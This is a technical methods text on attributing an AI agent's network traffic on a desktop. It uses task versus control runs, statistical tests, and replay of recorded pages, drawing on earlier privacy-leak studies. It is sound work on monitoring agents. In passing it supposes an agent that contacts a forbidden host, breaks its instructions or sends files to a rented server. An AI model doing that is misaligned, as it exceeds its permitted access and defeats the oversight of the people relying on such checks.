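The two set-ups also differed in their Linux versions and network speeds, so containers may not be the only cause. Virtual interfaces can pass data in larger blocks than physical networks carry, which is one possible explanation. The result is reassuring for anyone who only needs a list of connections, but the ten activities were all scripted commands between test machines and included no browser or agent. Patterns in the number or size of packets recorded in a container may not be reliable for recognising an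 agent on a laptop.

Some software also changes its behaviour when it detects a virtual machine, and some malware does nothing at all. A browser without graphics hardware may load a page differently, and a website may show a CAPTCHA to a visitor whose IP address belongs to a data centre. Li and colleagues acknowledge that timing in the part of their dataset collected in controlled local environments may differ from timing in real use.

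A bare container with its own resolver is probably the best choice for finding out which hosts a command-line agent contacts. But if the evaluator wants to know what happens to the agent's files on an employee's desktop, they have to leave the sync client and the browser's services running and find another way to separate those programs' connections from the ones the task caused.

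## Comparing runs with a task and without one

On a desktop that keeps its sync client and browser services, an evaluator can compare task runs with control runs. In the simplest version, the evaluator makes one recording of each kind and deletes from the task run every destination that also appears in the control. This doesn't work well because a lot of background traffic is intermittent. If a background destination appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, then m control runs all miss it with probability

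(1 − p)^m.

A single control run has a 90% chance of missing a destination that appears in one run in ten. Five control runs will all miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring that below 5%.

A machine can have many such destinations. If it has 40, each with p = 0.1, an average of four appear in any task run. About 2.4 of those (40 × 0.1 × 0.59) appear in none of the five control runs, so they look as if the task caused them.

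Connections made on slow timers are harder to catch. Suppose a service checks for updates every five hours. A ten-minute run includes the check with probability 10/300, or 0.033, so even 20 controls catch it only about half the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to below 5% takes 89 controls, or nearly 15 hours of recording. With twenty-minute runs, the number falls to 44, but the recording time stays about the same. One unbroken five-hour recording would catch the check for certain. It therefore makes sense to record the machine while it sits idle for a day, as Leith did with his browsers, and list the background destinations it contacts. The short controls are still necessary for comparing frequencies and amounts.

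### A ladder of controls

Comparing an idle machine with one running the full ferry task mixes several causes of network connections. The browser opened, the harness reported its usage, the ferry page loaded advertising, and the agent picked some sites over others. A series of control runs can separate these causes.

| Run | What happens in it | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine idle | The operating system and sync client run, and nobody uses them | Their timers |
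| Browser open | Chromium also shows a blank page | The browser's start-up traffic and timers |
| Harness without a task | The harness also starts and waits for a prompt | Sign-in, version checks and usage reports |
| Trivial offline task | The agent sorts a short list in a local file | Model calls, and reports that accompany tool use |
| Script without an agent | A script opens the pages that the agent visited in an earlier run | What the pages and the browser do for any visitor |
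| Full task | The agent researches ferry fares | The agent's searches, commands and choice of pages |

In the fourth row, only the task is offline; the harness still sends the conversation to the model provider. The file should be outside the synchronised folder, or the sync client will upload it.

The script run has page visits but no working agent, so it doesn't build on the row above it. Comparing it with the open browser shows which connections the visits cause. Comparing it with the full task shows what the agent and harness add, and leaving the harness waiting at its prompt while the script runs removes some of the harness's share from that difference. The full task needs far more model calls than sorting a list, so usage reports that accompany each call will be more frequent. The evaluator can allow for this by counting reports per model call instead of per run.

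Conwill and colleagues used a similar series of steps in their study of ordinary software. After the idle hours with the bare system and with a browser, they left web applications such as Gmail and Slack open but unused for ten minutes, and then used them.

Deleting the addresses found at the lower rungs left a lot of background traffic in the recordings, so the researchers also compared operating systems. If a system's idle recording included connections to an organisation, but the browser recordings on the other system did not, they marked those connections as probably the system's own. For example, the Chrome recordings included connections to Microsoft on Windows but not on Ubuntu, so Windows is the more likely source. An evaluator could make the same comparison by giving the agent its task on both systems, although the agent might work differently on each.

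The script has to use the same browser and settings as the agent. When Conwill and colleagues sent messages in Slack, Chrome and Firefox each contacted several advertising companies, while Brave contacted none, probably because it blocks trackers. A script run in Brave would be a poor control for an agent in Chrome, because all of Slack's advertising traffic would seem to come from the agent.

### Making the runs comparable

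All the runs under one condition form an arm of the comparison. The evaluator should keep everything the same across arms except the factor under study.

The two runs should be recorded for the same length of time, because a longer recording captures more connections triggered by timers. If the agent finishes the ferry task in eight minutes, recording should still continue to minute 20. Conwill and colleagues compared ten-minute application recordings with hour-long controls. The longer controls help when listing background addresses, but the raw counts in the two recordings aren't comparable.

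Every run should start from the same snapshot. If that also restarts the timers at the same point, the runs aren't independent, and the formula above overstates how thorough a set of controls is. A random wait before recording starts, drawn from the same distribution for every arm, corrects this for timers no longer than the maximum wait.

Restoring a snapshot also doesn't reset anything on a server. For *Big Help or Big Brother?*, the researchers created a new browser profile for each experiment and, where they could, a new account with the assistant. Some assistants accepted only a Google or Apple login, so they reused one Google account and deleted its history each time. They acknowledge that the assistants' servers may have kept some of the data. An agent product with a memory feature could likewise behave differently in its tenth run because its server kept data from earlier runs.

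Finally, the evaluator should shuffle the order of the runs. If all the controls run on Monday and all the task runs on Tuesday, and a browser update comes out overnight, the update server will appear in every task run and in no control. Adding more runs on the same two days would make it look more certain, wrongly, that the task caused the connection. Shuffling spreads the effects of such events, and of changes in web pages and servers, across both groups.

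Some task runs will fail, for instance because the agent stops to ask a question. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study that identifies web agents by the traces they leave on a test site, used a prompt designed to keep agents from stalling on a page, asking for clarification or merely describing what they found. Some runs will fail even so, and the evaluator should decide beforehand whether to count them, because dropping runs with little network activity afterwards overstates how much activity the task runs produced.

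### Testing whether a destination belongs to the task

Suppose a newspaper's server appears in all n task runs and in none of n control runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the task made no difference. The server appears in n of the 2n runs. If the task were irrelevant, every way of choosing those n runs would be equally likely, and only one choice consists of exactly the task runs. Writing C(2n, n) for the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n, the probability is

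P = 1/C(2n, n).

| Runs per arm | Ways to choose | P for a perfect split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00029 |

Five runs per arm are ample for testing one destination at the usual threshold of 0.05, but an evaluator usually tests many. If the recordings contain 60 destinations, all contacted only by background processes, testing each at 0.05 could produce as many as three false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.00083.

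With five runs per arm, no destination can meet that threshold, because even a perfect split gives P = 0.0040. With six, a perfect split still just misses it. Seven runs per arm are enough, but only for a perfect split. A server that appears in six of the seven task runs and no control run gives P = 0.0023. This is a limitation with agents, which often take different routes to the same answer. At ten runs per arm, a server that appears in no control run can be absent from two task runs and still pass (P = 0.00036), but not from three (P = 0.0015).

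Adding controls is usually cheaper than adding task runs, because most controls need few or no model calls. With n task runs and m controls, a perfect split between the two groups gives a p-value of 1/C(n + m, n). Five task runs and eight controls pass at 1/1,287, or 0.00078, and three task runs and eighteen controls pass at 1/1,330, or 0.00075.

These calculations assume that the evaluator shuffled all the runs freely. The evaluator can instead pair each task run with a control and toss a coin to decide which goes first. Pairing protects better against gradual changes, but n pairs have only 2^n possible orders. If the test relies on the coin tosses alone, a perfect split in seven pairs gives a p-value of 1/128, and it takes eleven pairs to get below 0.00083.

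The Bonferroni correction is sometimes too strict. If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent contacted one forbidden host, and names it before looking at the recordings, there is only one test and four runs per arm are enough (P = 1/70). For a first list of sites worth examining, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable alternative. It limits the expected share of false entries on the list instead of the chance of having any. It sorts the P values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/60. With five runs per arm, five destinations with perfect splits would all pass, because 0.0040 is below 0.05 × 5/60. With only four such destinations, the procedure would normally accept none of them.

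The evaluator also has to decide before testing what counts as one destination, and server names are usually better than addresses. In the recordings by Conwill and colleagues, Instagram contacted telecom companies in Pakistan, Iraq and India from Chrome, one in Uzbekistan from Firefox and one in Algeria from Brave. A list by address or network owner would show these as five unrelated destinations, each present in one recording. If the destinations kept changing like that, no number of runs would make any of them significant.

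### Destinations that appear in both arms

Many destinations appear in both arms, so the evaluator has to compare the amount of data sent to them in each arm. For example, the sync client contacts its server in every control run, so the evaluator has to check whether it sends more when the agent saves notes.

The evaluator can answer this with a permutation test, which uses the same reasoning as Fisher's test. The evaluator calculates the difference between the arms' averages, reassigns the labels "task" and "control" to the runs in every possible way, and finds the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large. Suppose that the sync client uploads 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 11 kilobytes in seven control runs, and 31, 33, 34, 36, 38, 40 and 47 in seven task runs. No other labelling gives as large a difference, so P = 1/3,432. The averages are 8 and 37 kilobytes, so the task added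 about 29 kilobytes per run.

If the lowest task run had been 10 kilobytes instead of 31, it would have fallen below the highest control. One other labelling of the runs would then separate the arms better, so P would be 2/3,432, or 0.00058, which is still below the threshold for 60 destinations. With only seven runs in each arm, a test on amounts can therefore meet the threshold despite some overlap, whereas a present-or-absent test fails if there is a single exception.

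These tests need to use the run, not the connection, as the unit of analysis. If a single package update produced the 4,277 contacts with Canonical in one of Conwill and colleagues' recordings, they count as one event. Treating them as independent observations would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

One large download, such as a browser's first Safe Browsing list, can dominate the average number of bytes. Medians or ranks reduce its influence, but they also hide a rare large upload, which may be what an investigator is looking for. The number of connections, the bytes sent and the bytes received are worth testing separately, with each counted as an additional test in the correction for multiple comparisons.

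Sometimes the difference is so large that no statistical test is needed. An idle hour with Firefox on Ubuntu produced 18 contacts with Akamai, or about three per ten minutes. When Conwill and colleagues left TikTok open and unused for ten minutes, they recorded 2,255 contacts and 240,063 bytes to Akamai. They attributed some of that traffic to TikTok, even though the idle browser also contacted Akamai.

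The difference can also be negative when the task prevents connections, and a one-sided test for extra traffic would miss that effect.

### Where the method comes from

Software researchers developed this kind of comparison to find out what data programs send about their users. It is a form of differential testing, in which a tester runs a program twice with one input changed and attributes any change in the output to that input.

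Jung, Sheth and colleagues (2008), in *Privacy oracle*, compared programs' network traffic across runs. They ran each program in a virtual machine, changed its inputs and looked for corresponding changes in what it sent, without looking at its code or needing to know its protocol. They matched the recordings using alignment algorithms from computational biology, which find the stretches that two long sequences have in common. Among 26 popular applications, including media players and messaging clients, they found many small leaks that nobody had reported before, and some programs regularly sent identifying information unencrypted.

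Restoring a snapshot made the operating system behave almost identically each time, but it didn't remove randomness from the traffic itself. *Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis* (Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2017) points out that the earlier system couldn't handle random tokens or encryption and raised false alarms when messages arrived in a different order. The paper's system, AGRIGENTO, looks for Android apps that leak private information, such as the device's identifier or location, even when they disguise the data.

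AGRIGENTO first runs an app repeatedly with the same inputs and merges the recordings into a summary of the app's normal traffic. It then changes a piece of private information, runs the app again and looks for traffic that isn't in the summary. It records only the app's packets, which it identifies by the user ID that Android gives each app, so the app's traffic is already separated from the rest of the phone's before any runs are compared.

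After each baseline run, AGRIGENTO compares the new recording with the summary. It stops when three runs in a row have added nothing, or after 20 runs. This rule adapts well to complicated apps, but it doesn't guarantee that the baseline includes rare traffic. A destination with a 10% chance of being contacted in each run has a 73% chance of being absent from a given set of three runs.

Repetition alone achieved little. Continella and colleagues tried the comparison on 100 popular apps without removing any randomness, and almost none settled down within 20 runs. They had examined 15 apps to find out why, and the causes included random identifiers, timestamps, readings such as free memory, encryption, and values assigned by servers. AGRIGENTO deals with each one differently:

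- It records the times that the app reads in its first run and supplies the same times in later runs.
- It replaces random numbers with a fixed list, and readings such as free memory with constants.
- It records what the app passes to Android's encryption functions, so it can match encrypted text with the original.
- It ignores values that a server had sent to the app earlier in the run.

A program called Monkey tapped the screen for ten minutes per run, with a fixed seed so that the taps were the same each time. Differences in loading time could still make an app follow a different execution path, so AGRIGENTO needed several baseline runs.

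To check how much randomness remained, Continella and colleagues compared runs in which they had changed nothing, so any alarm was false. Of 200 apps, 55 raised a false alarm when AGRIGENTO stopped after one run that showed nothing new, and 39 did when it waited for three such runs. Waiting for five left the number at 39 but raised the average number of runs from 7.76 to 10.92. An evaluator can do the same check with little extra work by splitting the control runs into two groups and comparing them as if one group had been given the task.

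In the main test, AGRIGENTO flagged leaks in 46 of the 100 most popular apps of July 2016. The researchers confirmed 42 by hand, partly by reverse engineering the apps' code, and judged the other four probable false alarms. They found no missed leaks, but acknowledge they can't rule them out without a complete list of true leaks.

These results came from changing all the private information at once. When the researchers changed one item at a time to find out which was leaking, false alarms became much more common. The Android ID tests produced 38 correct detections and 5 false alarms, while the phone number tests produced 16 false alarms and no correct detections. An app with leftover randomness produces some difference whatever the tester changes, and the method attributes that difference to the changed item. Similarly, a comparison of agent runs may show quite reliably that the task changed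 the machine's traffic and still be wrong about a particular destination.

Continella and colleagues treat every unexplained difference as a potential leak, which is sensible for a privacy check because a person can examine the alarms afterwards. It would be a bad default for someone deciding whether an agent broke its instructions, who should withhold judgment when a connection is unexplained. AGRIGENTO makes an exception for some Google libraries, ignoring their differences because it couldn't remove the randomness in them, so it might miss a leak through those libraries.

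AGRIGENTO could also keep the taps almost identical and change one value. The ferry evaluator can't do this, because giving an agent a task changes nearly everything that happens on the machine.

### Recent comparisons with agents

Recent studies of agents and AI browsers use parts of this method, mostly for other purposes. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of how websites block automated visitors and what trackers those visitors encounter, comes closest to the script control. It compares four scripted crawlers with two agents, and runs each agent with and without a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from a home connection. The extra runs separate the effect of the network address from the effect of the agent.

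The scripted crawlers follow links on each site in the order they find them, while the agents choose which links to follow. A difference between them therefore reflects both the agent's presence and the different pages visited. For attribution, the script should replay the agent's list of pages.

For some smaller experiments, the study used 450 sites on which one of its agents had already loaded a page and recorded tracker activity. This is practical, but it favors that agent in any comparison on those sites. An evaluator who picks pages for the script control from successful task runs introduces a similar bias, and should at least replay the failed visits too.

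*Whose Agent Are You?* gives every agent the same instructions on the same test site. Three open-source agents also share one model, GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between them come from the agent software. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents each run on their own company's model, so the study treats each agent and its model as a single unit. The control ladder has the same limitation with commercial products, because an evaluator may not be able to start the harness without also starting some of its online services.

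In the "control" arm of the audit in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, the researchers questioned an assistant that they had told nothing about the user, to find out whether its answers changed once it had information. This arm is therefore not a run without a task. They repeated each prompting experiment three times, took the majority answer, and analysed the traffic from the most representative run. That suits a study of what assistants collect, but it would miss a destination that appeared in only one of the other two runs.

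None of these studies was designed to subtract a machine's background traffic from an agent's, so the error rates for doing so are still unknown. AGRIGENTO's error rates were measured on phone apps from ten years ago.

### Background services that respond to activity

The most serious problem with subtraction is that background services behave differently when someone is using the machine. Let A be the traffic that the agent and its tools send, B₁ what all the other software sends while the agent works, and B₀ what that software sends on an idle machine. The task run contains A + B₁ and the control contains B₀, so the difference is

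A + (B₁ − B₀).

The evaluator wants to measure A, and B₁ − B₀ is the error. More control runs give a more precise figure for B₀ but don't reduce this error, and they can make the wrong result more convincing. For example, if opening any page causes the browser to consult a phishing-check service, that service may appear in all seven task runs and in no idle control. It would then pass the strictest test above, even though it is a background connection.

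The test is correct to count the lookup in that case, because the lookup is a triggered connection. But it would be a mistake to read the result as a list of what the agent contacted.

Deferred updates are harder to attribute. Suppose a browser component has an update waiting and downloads it the next time somebody opens the browser. Nobody opens it on the idle machine, so the download appears only in the task runs. A twenty-minute control can't show that the download would have happened anyway when the machine's owner came back that evening, and that the agent only triggered it a few hours early.

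Subtracting the control average can also undercount the agent's traffic. Some maintenance jobs wait until the machine is idle, so they run during the controls but not during the task. If such a job downloads from the same cloud provider as the agent, its downloads are subtracted from the agent's.

The best remedy is a control in which the machine is equally busy. The script run is such a control because it makes the browser do the same work, including the phishing checks and any update that waits for the browser to open. It brings B₀ close to B₁ for everything that depends on page visits. The script should open the pages at the agent's pace and enter addresses the same way, by typing if the agent typed. It should also control the browser through the same interface as the agent, because some sites respond differently to visitors they identify as automated. Two of the scripted crawlers in *Beyond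 the Landing Page* use modified software to make the automation less noticeable.

No script reproduces everything an agent does. An agent may wait a minute for the model between clicks, which gives the browser's own jobs time to run, and it may download a file that triggers a malware scan. The evaluator can add these actions to the script, but must know in advance which ones matter. One way to measure the remaining error is to plant connections with a known origin.

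### From a difference between arms to a single connection

Comparing runs with a task to runs without one shows how much the task changes, on average over many runs, the chance or amount of traffic from this machine to a destination. It doesn't establish why a particular connection occurred, such as one at 6 minutes 12 seconds in the fourth run.

Suppose a server appears in 90% of task runs and 30% of control runs. If the task never prevents a connection, the server would have appeared in 30% of the task runs anyway, so the task accounts for 60 of every 90 appearances, or 67%. If the task sometimes prevents a connection, its share could be as high as 70 of every 90, or 78%. Background processes therefore account for between 22% and 33% of the appearances, but the comparison doesn't show which ones.

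A server that appears in no control run may still be contacted without the task. After seven such controls, the true share of runs without the task that contact the server could still be as high as 35%, because at that rate all seven would miss it about 5% of the time. After 29 controls, the limit is about 10%. Even a true share of zero would show only that the task caused the connection, not whether the connection was direct or triggered.

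A single run can also contain several connections to the same server. In the earlier example, the task added about 29 kilobytes to the sync client's uploads. If the client connected to its server three times, the extra data may have gone through any or all of those connections. To find out, the evaluator needs details of each connection, such as which process opened it and when.

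## When web pages, servers and the agent itself change between runs

Every run can start from the same snapshot, but the live web and the agent still change between runs. An hour later, the ferry company's page may show a different advertisement or load its fonts from a different address, and the agent may search for something else even when given the same prompt.

Shuffling the runs and adding more of them reduces the error from random changes, but not from changes that consistently affect the agent and control runs differently. If a website blocks the agent's browser as a robot but lets the control script through, the difference will persist however often the evaluator repeats the runs.

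### Changes in web pages

Advertising is probably the most common reason that two visits to a page produce different connections. Many pages auction their advertising space while they load. The browser then fetches an image or script from the winner's host and often contacts companies that measure whether anyone saw the advertisement. Two identical visits a minute apart can therefore connect to different companies.

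Sites also run experiments that randomly assign each visitor one version of a page, and they usually store the assignment in a cookie. Restoring a snapshot from before the first visit deletes that cookie, so each run may get a different version. Personalisation changes a page according to the visitor's location, account or earlier visits. A news site changes its stories, and the videos and social-media posts embedded in them, throughout the day.

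An unchanged page can behave differently between runs because its scripts use random numbers. *A study of HTTP/2's Server Push Performance Potential* (2022) points out that a random number can make a script run different code or become part of an address that the script requests. The full web addresses requested may therefore differ between two runs even when the page contacts the same servers.

These changes can cause errors in both directions. A host that won one auction during a task run looks specific to the task. But if the task always leads to an advertising company and a different host answers each time, no single host may appear often enough to pass a statistical test.

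### How much repeated visits differ

The largest measurement of this variation seems to be a 2023 study by Demir and others. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (Mughal, Bilal and Fatima, 2026) reports that they visited 1.7 million pages with five different setups and got divergent results even from identical configurations. Its summary of the study doesn't include the size of the differences, so it supports repeating visits but not any particular number of repeats. The paper also cites a 2021 study that found significant differences between identical crawling setups.

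Mughal and colleagues visited two pages on each of 18 sites three times, with a fresh browser context for each visit. One site made 2,684 requests per page load, 447 times as many as the site with the fewest. A page full of advertising may therefore need far more repeat visits than a plain government page.

Researchers used to pay little attention to changes between runs. *A comparison of web privacy protection techniques* (Mazel, Garnier and Fukuda, 2017) reviewed eight earlier comparisons of tools that block trackers. Only one had visited each site more than once to reduce measurement error, and it did not explain why it used three visits.

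*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) reports how much the number of tracker requests varied across 25 independent crawls of google.com. Tracker requests were those that matched published lists of advertising and tracking addresses.

| Stage of the visit | Average tracker requests | Range over 25 crawls |
|---|---|---|
| Before touching the cookie notice | 14.1 | 14–15 |
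| After accepting cookies | 17.1 | 17–18 |
| After rejecting cookies | 17.4 | 17–24 |

The average after rejecting is so close to 17 that the crawl with 24 requests must have been an outlier. If an evaluator compared one task run with one control run, and the task run happened to be that crawl, the task would seem to have caused about seven extra tracker requests.

Clarke and Mehrnezhad call the counts highly stable, which is fair for this page. But Google's home page is simple and doesn't normally carry auctioned advertisements, so counts for the ferry company's site or a newspaper's would probably vary more. The counts are also for requests, and one connection can carry many requests, so the number of connections may vary more or less than the number of requests.

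Their main study, which reached 2,061 sites in May 2026, gives a hint of the variation elsewhere. The crawler first visited a site without clicking anything, then cleared the browser's state and visited again, this time accepting cookies. Of the 899 sites where it managed to accept, 774 made more tracker requests in the second visit, 66 made the same number and 59 made fewer. Accepting cookies gives a site little reason to track less, so ordinary variation between visits may explain many of the 59 decreases.

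### Changes in servers and addresses

A site's IP address in the capture can change between runs even if the page stays the same. Large sites spread their visitors over many servers, and content-delivery networks try to send each visitor to a nearby copy. The DNS answer can depend on the time, the resolver and the network the query comes from.

Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, measured how the network affects the addresses returned when a name is looked up. They compared four commercial virtual private networks (VPNs), which forward a customer's traffic so that it reaches the internet from another place. For each of 14 countries, they looked up the same names through different VPNs and compared the sets of addresses returned. The names were those of 25,000 sites and 25,000 "dependencies", the hosts from which pages load scripts, fonts and similar material.

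Two VPNs in the same country received different sets of addresses for 12% of site names and 31% of dependency names. When the sets differed, they usually had almost no addresses in common.

Suppose the ferry company's page loads material from 30 hosts. At a rate of 31%, about nine of them would have different addresses if the task run and the control run went through different VPNs. An evaluator who subtracted the control run's addresses from the task run's would then report them as new destinations, even though the page and the visitor were the same. Runs an hour apart on the same network may differ less, but the study's lookups don't measure that.

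VPNs can send requests to servers in different countries even when their exits are in the same country. In Chile, ExpressVPN sent 57.1% of page requests to servers in Brazil, while two other VPNs sent less than 3% there. Distance between exits doesn't explain most of the variation. In one country, VPN exits in the same city got different results for 9.0% of lookups, and exits about 3,200 kilometres apart got different results for roughly 10%. Some VPN providers also intercept DNS queries and answer them with their own resolver, so specifying a resolver in the machine's settings may have no effect.

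Chromium may also use QUIC in one run and fall back to TCP in the next because a firewall blocked QUIC or a reply came too slowly. Because a connection is defined partly by its protocol, the same page visit then produces a different entry in the capture. The number of connections can change too. Under HTTP/2, a browser can use one connection for two site names if both resolve to the same address and the server's certificate covers both. If DNS returns separate addresses the next day, the browser opens two connections.

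Some servers also treat networks differently on purpose. In *The Blind Men and the Internet*, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2019) visited 5,000 popular domains from a university, a home connection, an Amazon data centre and the anonymity network Tor. Some page frames from outside companies loaded fairly often at the university and the home but never in the data centre. The study is seven years old, so relying on its proportions today would be unwise, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't run the agent at home and the control script in the cloud.

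### Changes in the agent

An agent can visit different sites during the ferry task even if every page stays the same. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one run may begin with the search "ferry fares 2015" and another with "ferry price history". The first search may lead to a newspaper and the second to a government report. Each page affects the next choice, so a small difference in minute 1 can lead to a largely different list of sites by minute 20. The provider may also update the model between runs without changing its name.

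Changes in the page can change the agent's route too. If a pop-up covers the fare table in one run, the agent may give up and look elsewhere. A single click can also greatly change traffic. On the sites with cookie notices that Clarke and Mehrnezhad studied, tracker requests averaged 43.4 before any click, 218.5 after accepting and 44.5 after rejecting. The averages cover somewhat different sets of sites because the crawler couldn't operate every notice. Still, an agent that accepts cookies in four runs and rejects them in three will produce very uneven traffic from the same page.

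A simple model shows how the agent's variation combines with the page's. Suppose an agent opens K pages, and each page produces c connections on average, with a standard deviation of s. If the pages vary independently of each other and of K, the variance of the total number of connections is

mean(K) × s² + c² × variance(K).

Suppose the agent opens six pages on average, with a standard deviation of two, and each page produces 40 connections on average, with a standard deviation of ten. The first term, which comes from variation in connections per page, is 6 × 100 = 600. The second, which comes from variation in how many pages the agent opens, is 1,600 × 4 = 6,400, more than nine-tenths of the total variance.

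The total averages 240 connections, with a standard deviation of about 84. The evaluator would need 49 runs to estimate that average with a standard error of 5%. If a script always opened six such pages, the standard deviation would be about 24, and five runs would be enough. Freezing the pages therefore helps much less in this example than fixing the route. Real agents break the model's assumptions, for instance by opening more pages when the first ones are poor, but the model is still useful for deciding where to spend effort.

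Even a fixed program doesn't always visit the same pages. Jueckstock and colleagues' crawlers clicked and scrolled at random to find further pages, using the same random seed in each location, but the researchers didn't try to make them visit the same pages. In 5,310 of 25,000 matched sets (21%), the crawlers completed different numbers of pages, even though they ran the same software and started together. These figures are for one browser configuration and exclude Tor.

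### Measuring variation within each arm

Before comparing the arms, the evaluator can measure how much runs within one arm differ. One way is to count, for each control run, the destinations that appear in no other run in that arm. If a typical run of the page-visiting script has three such hosts, three new hosts in a task run are not unusual. With seven script runs, each is compared with the other six, so each task run should also be compared with only six. Including the seventh would make new hosts slightly rarer.

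Another way is to compare the whole lists. The Jaccard similarity of two runs is the number of destinations they share divided by the number that appear in either. If each run contacts 40 hosts and they share 30, the lists contain 50 different hosts, so the similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. If the average similarity between two script runs is 0.6, and the average between a task run and a script run is also 0.6, this measure shows no difference due to the agent. The agent could still have contacted a forbidden host, because one host barely changes the average.

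Mazel and colleagues compared amounts of traffic using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It can detect a difference even when the average is unchanged, such as when the agent makes the number of requests vary much more. That suits their comparison across many websites. With seven runs per arm, the test can detect only large differences.

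Extra script runs show only the variation in pages and servers. To learn how much the agent varies, the evaluator has to run the agent itself more times.

### Grouping destinations

The evaluator can reduce the number of apparent changes by replacing each host name with its registered domain, so that "px41.adfirm.example" becomes "adfirm.example". Mazel and colleagues counted domains instead of hosts for a similar reason. They argued that the number of hosts reflects how a tracking company arranges its network, which didn't matter for their comparison.

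Grouping connections by domain can still be too narrow or too broad. One company may own many domains, as Google does, so a switch between two of them looks like a new destination. A cloud service may give thousands of customers names under a single domain, and grouping by that domain would merge them all. The Public Suffix List, which browser makers use to tell where separately controlled names begin, handles many of these shared domains but not all.

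If the capture contains addresses but no names, the evaluator can group the addresses by the organisation that operates each network. Singh and colleagues did this with their DNS results, and disagreement between VPNs fell from 12% to 2% for site names and from 31% to 4% for dependencies. They counted two sets of addresses as different unless the sets matched exactly, but counted two sets of organisations as agreeing if the sets overlapped at all. The looser rule could account for part of the drop, but probably only a small part, because the address sets that differed had little in common.

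Whole pages were less consistent than single names. When Singh and colleagues loaded pages in a browser, the sets of organisations contacted through two VPNs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.88, and only 43% of websites had identical sets for every pair of VPNs. In France, two VPNs reached netflix.com through entirely different organisations.

Grouping by operator also removes much of the information an investigator needs. Amazon's network hosts newspapers, advertisers, storage services and possibly a server that someone rented to receive stolen files. If the sync client connects to Amazon in every control run, "Amazon" appears in both arms, so a present-or-absent test cannot detect the agent's own connections to that network. It seems best to test by registered domain first, keep the exact names and addresses for later, and use the operator only where no name is available. An evaluator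 who tries several groupings and reports the one with the smallest P value will report too many false differences.

### Running both arms at the same moment

Starting the two arms together removes some of the differences caused by running them at different times. Jueckstock and colleagues used a shared counter to start four crawlers together. Each crawler added one when it was ready and then waited. The crawler that brought the counter to four sent a signal, and all four began. In all but 11 of 75,000 sets, they started within one second of each other.

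Singh and colleagues put each VPN connection in its own network namespace on one machine. Four copies of Chrome loaded each site at the same time, 25 times per VPN over three weeks in 2025. An evaluator could adapt this by giving the agent and the control separate namespaces and sending both through the same outside connection. The evaluator should randomly choose which namespace gets the task in each run, so that a fault in one namespace doesn't always affect the same side of the comparison.

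Synchronised runs need twice the capacity at any moment, and the slowest machine limits the rest. The home computer used by Jueckstock and colleagues could sustain only eight crawls at once, which limited every other location to eight as well. It also had less network capacity, and 28.75% of all failed page visits happened there, compared with 19.84% in the data centre. Starting both arms at the same second doesn't help much if one then times out more often.

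Sites may also react to the extra visitors. Singh and colleagues used four simultaneous connections, and they recommend a delay between launches for anyone using more, to avoid overloading servers or triggering request limits. They kept only 510,000 of 1.228 million page loads after removing sessions with VPN exits in the wrong place, error pages, redirected visits and other faults.

For agents, the main difficulty is that the runs soon diverge. The agent may open the fare page in minute 3 of one run and minute 11 of another, and nobody knows in advance which page it will choose. One solution is to pass each address the agent opens to a script on the control machine, which opens the same page a few seconds later, when the page has had little time to change. This doesn't work for pages behind a form or login unless the script can repeat those steps, and the script shouldn't repeat a purchase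 or send a message twice.

### Recording and replaying pages

An evaluator can remove more variation by recording pages once and replaying them in every later run. A decrypting proxy saves each request and its response during the first visit. During a replay, it looks up each new request in the recording and returns the saved response without contacting the real server.

The browser's own randomness has to be removed, as with AGRIGENTO's phone apps. *A study of HTTP/2's Server Push Performance Potential* used a modified Chromium with a fixed date, fixed random numbers and fixed sizes for all graphical elements. Without these fixed values, a page script might generate an address that isn't in the recording.

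In *Web Execution Bundles* (2025), Hantke, Snyder and colleagues tested how faithfully replaying recorded traffic reproduces a page. They loaded about 8,000 popular sites through two proxies that saved the traffic in the common archive formats HAR and WARC. They also inserted code into each page to log calls to browser functions for styling pages and for passing messages between parts of a page. They then replayed the archives and compared the resulting logs with those from the live visits.

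On average, the script calls on replayed pages differed from those on the live pages by 13.9% for HAR and 13.3% for WARC. Only about 54% of the counts of calls to a given function on a given site matched exactly. These figures don't measure network connections, so they don't show that replay loses 13% of a page's connections.

The reasons for the differences still matter for connections. One Google advertisement showed a static logo in the replay, but the live version fetched an advertisement from Google's servers after a few seconds. Sites that use Cloudflare to detect bots also tended to make fewer calls in the replay, probably because the check needs a live server. Other calls increased because replayed files arrive without network delay, so repeated actions start earlier.

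Hantke and colleagues' tool, WebREC, records what the browser does during the live visit instead of replaying the visit later. Its results differed from the live baseline by only 0.7%. For attribution, this suggests keeping a detailed browser log from each task run rather than recreating the run afterwards. Such a log can also help find which script made a request.

Replay can also fail when an agent requests something that wasn't recorded. If it searched for "ferry fares 2015" during the recording and "ferry price history" during the replay, the proxy has no results for the second search. If an agent makes 20 such choices, each with a 5% chance of leading outside the recording, the chance that the whole run stays inside is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

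If the agent requests a page that wasn't recorded, the proxy can return an error, but the agent will then take steps it wouldn't have taken on the live web. The proxy can also return the closest recorded page, which may give the agent the wrong information, or fetch the missing page from the live site and mark the request as new. The last option is usually the most useful, but the run no longer has fixed content, and the live server may reject an expired token from the recorded page.

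Replay also replaces the connections under study. The browser connects to the proxy instead of the advertising company, so the recording can't show which address the company would have used that day. The agent's model calls have to stay live. The proxy also needs a rule for Chromium's own traffic, since Hantke and colleagues found that the browser made more than 40 requests of its own per session, such as calls to its updater. If the proxy answers these with errors, the browser may retry and create traffic that wouldn't appear in an ordinary run.

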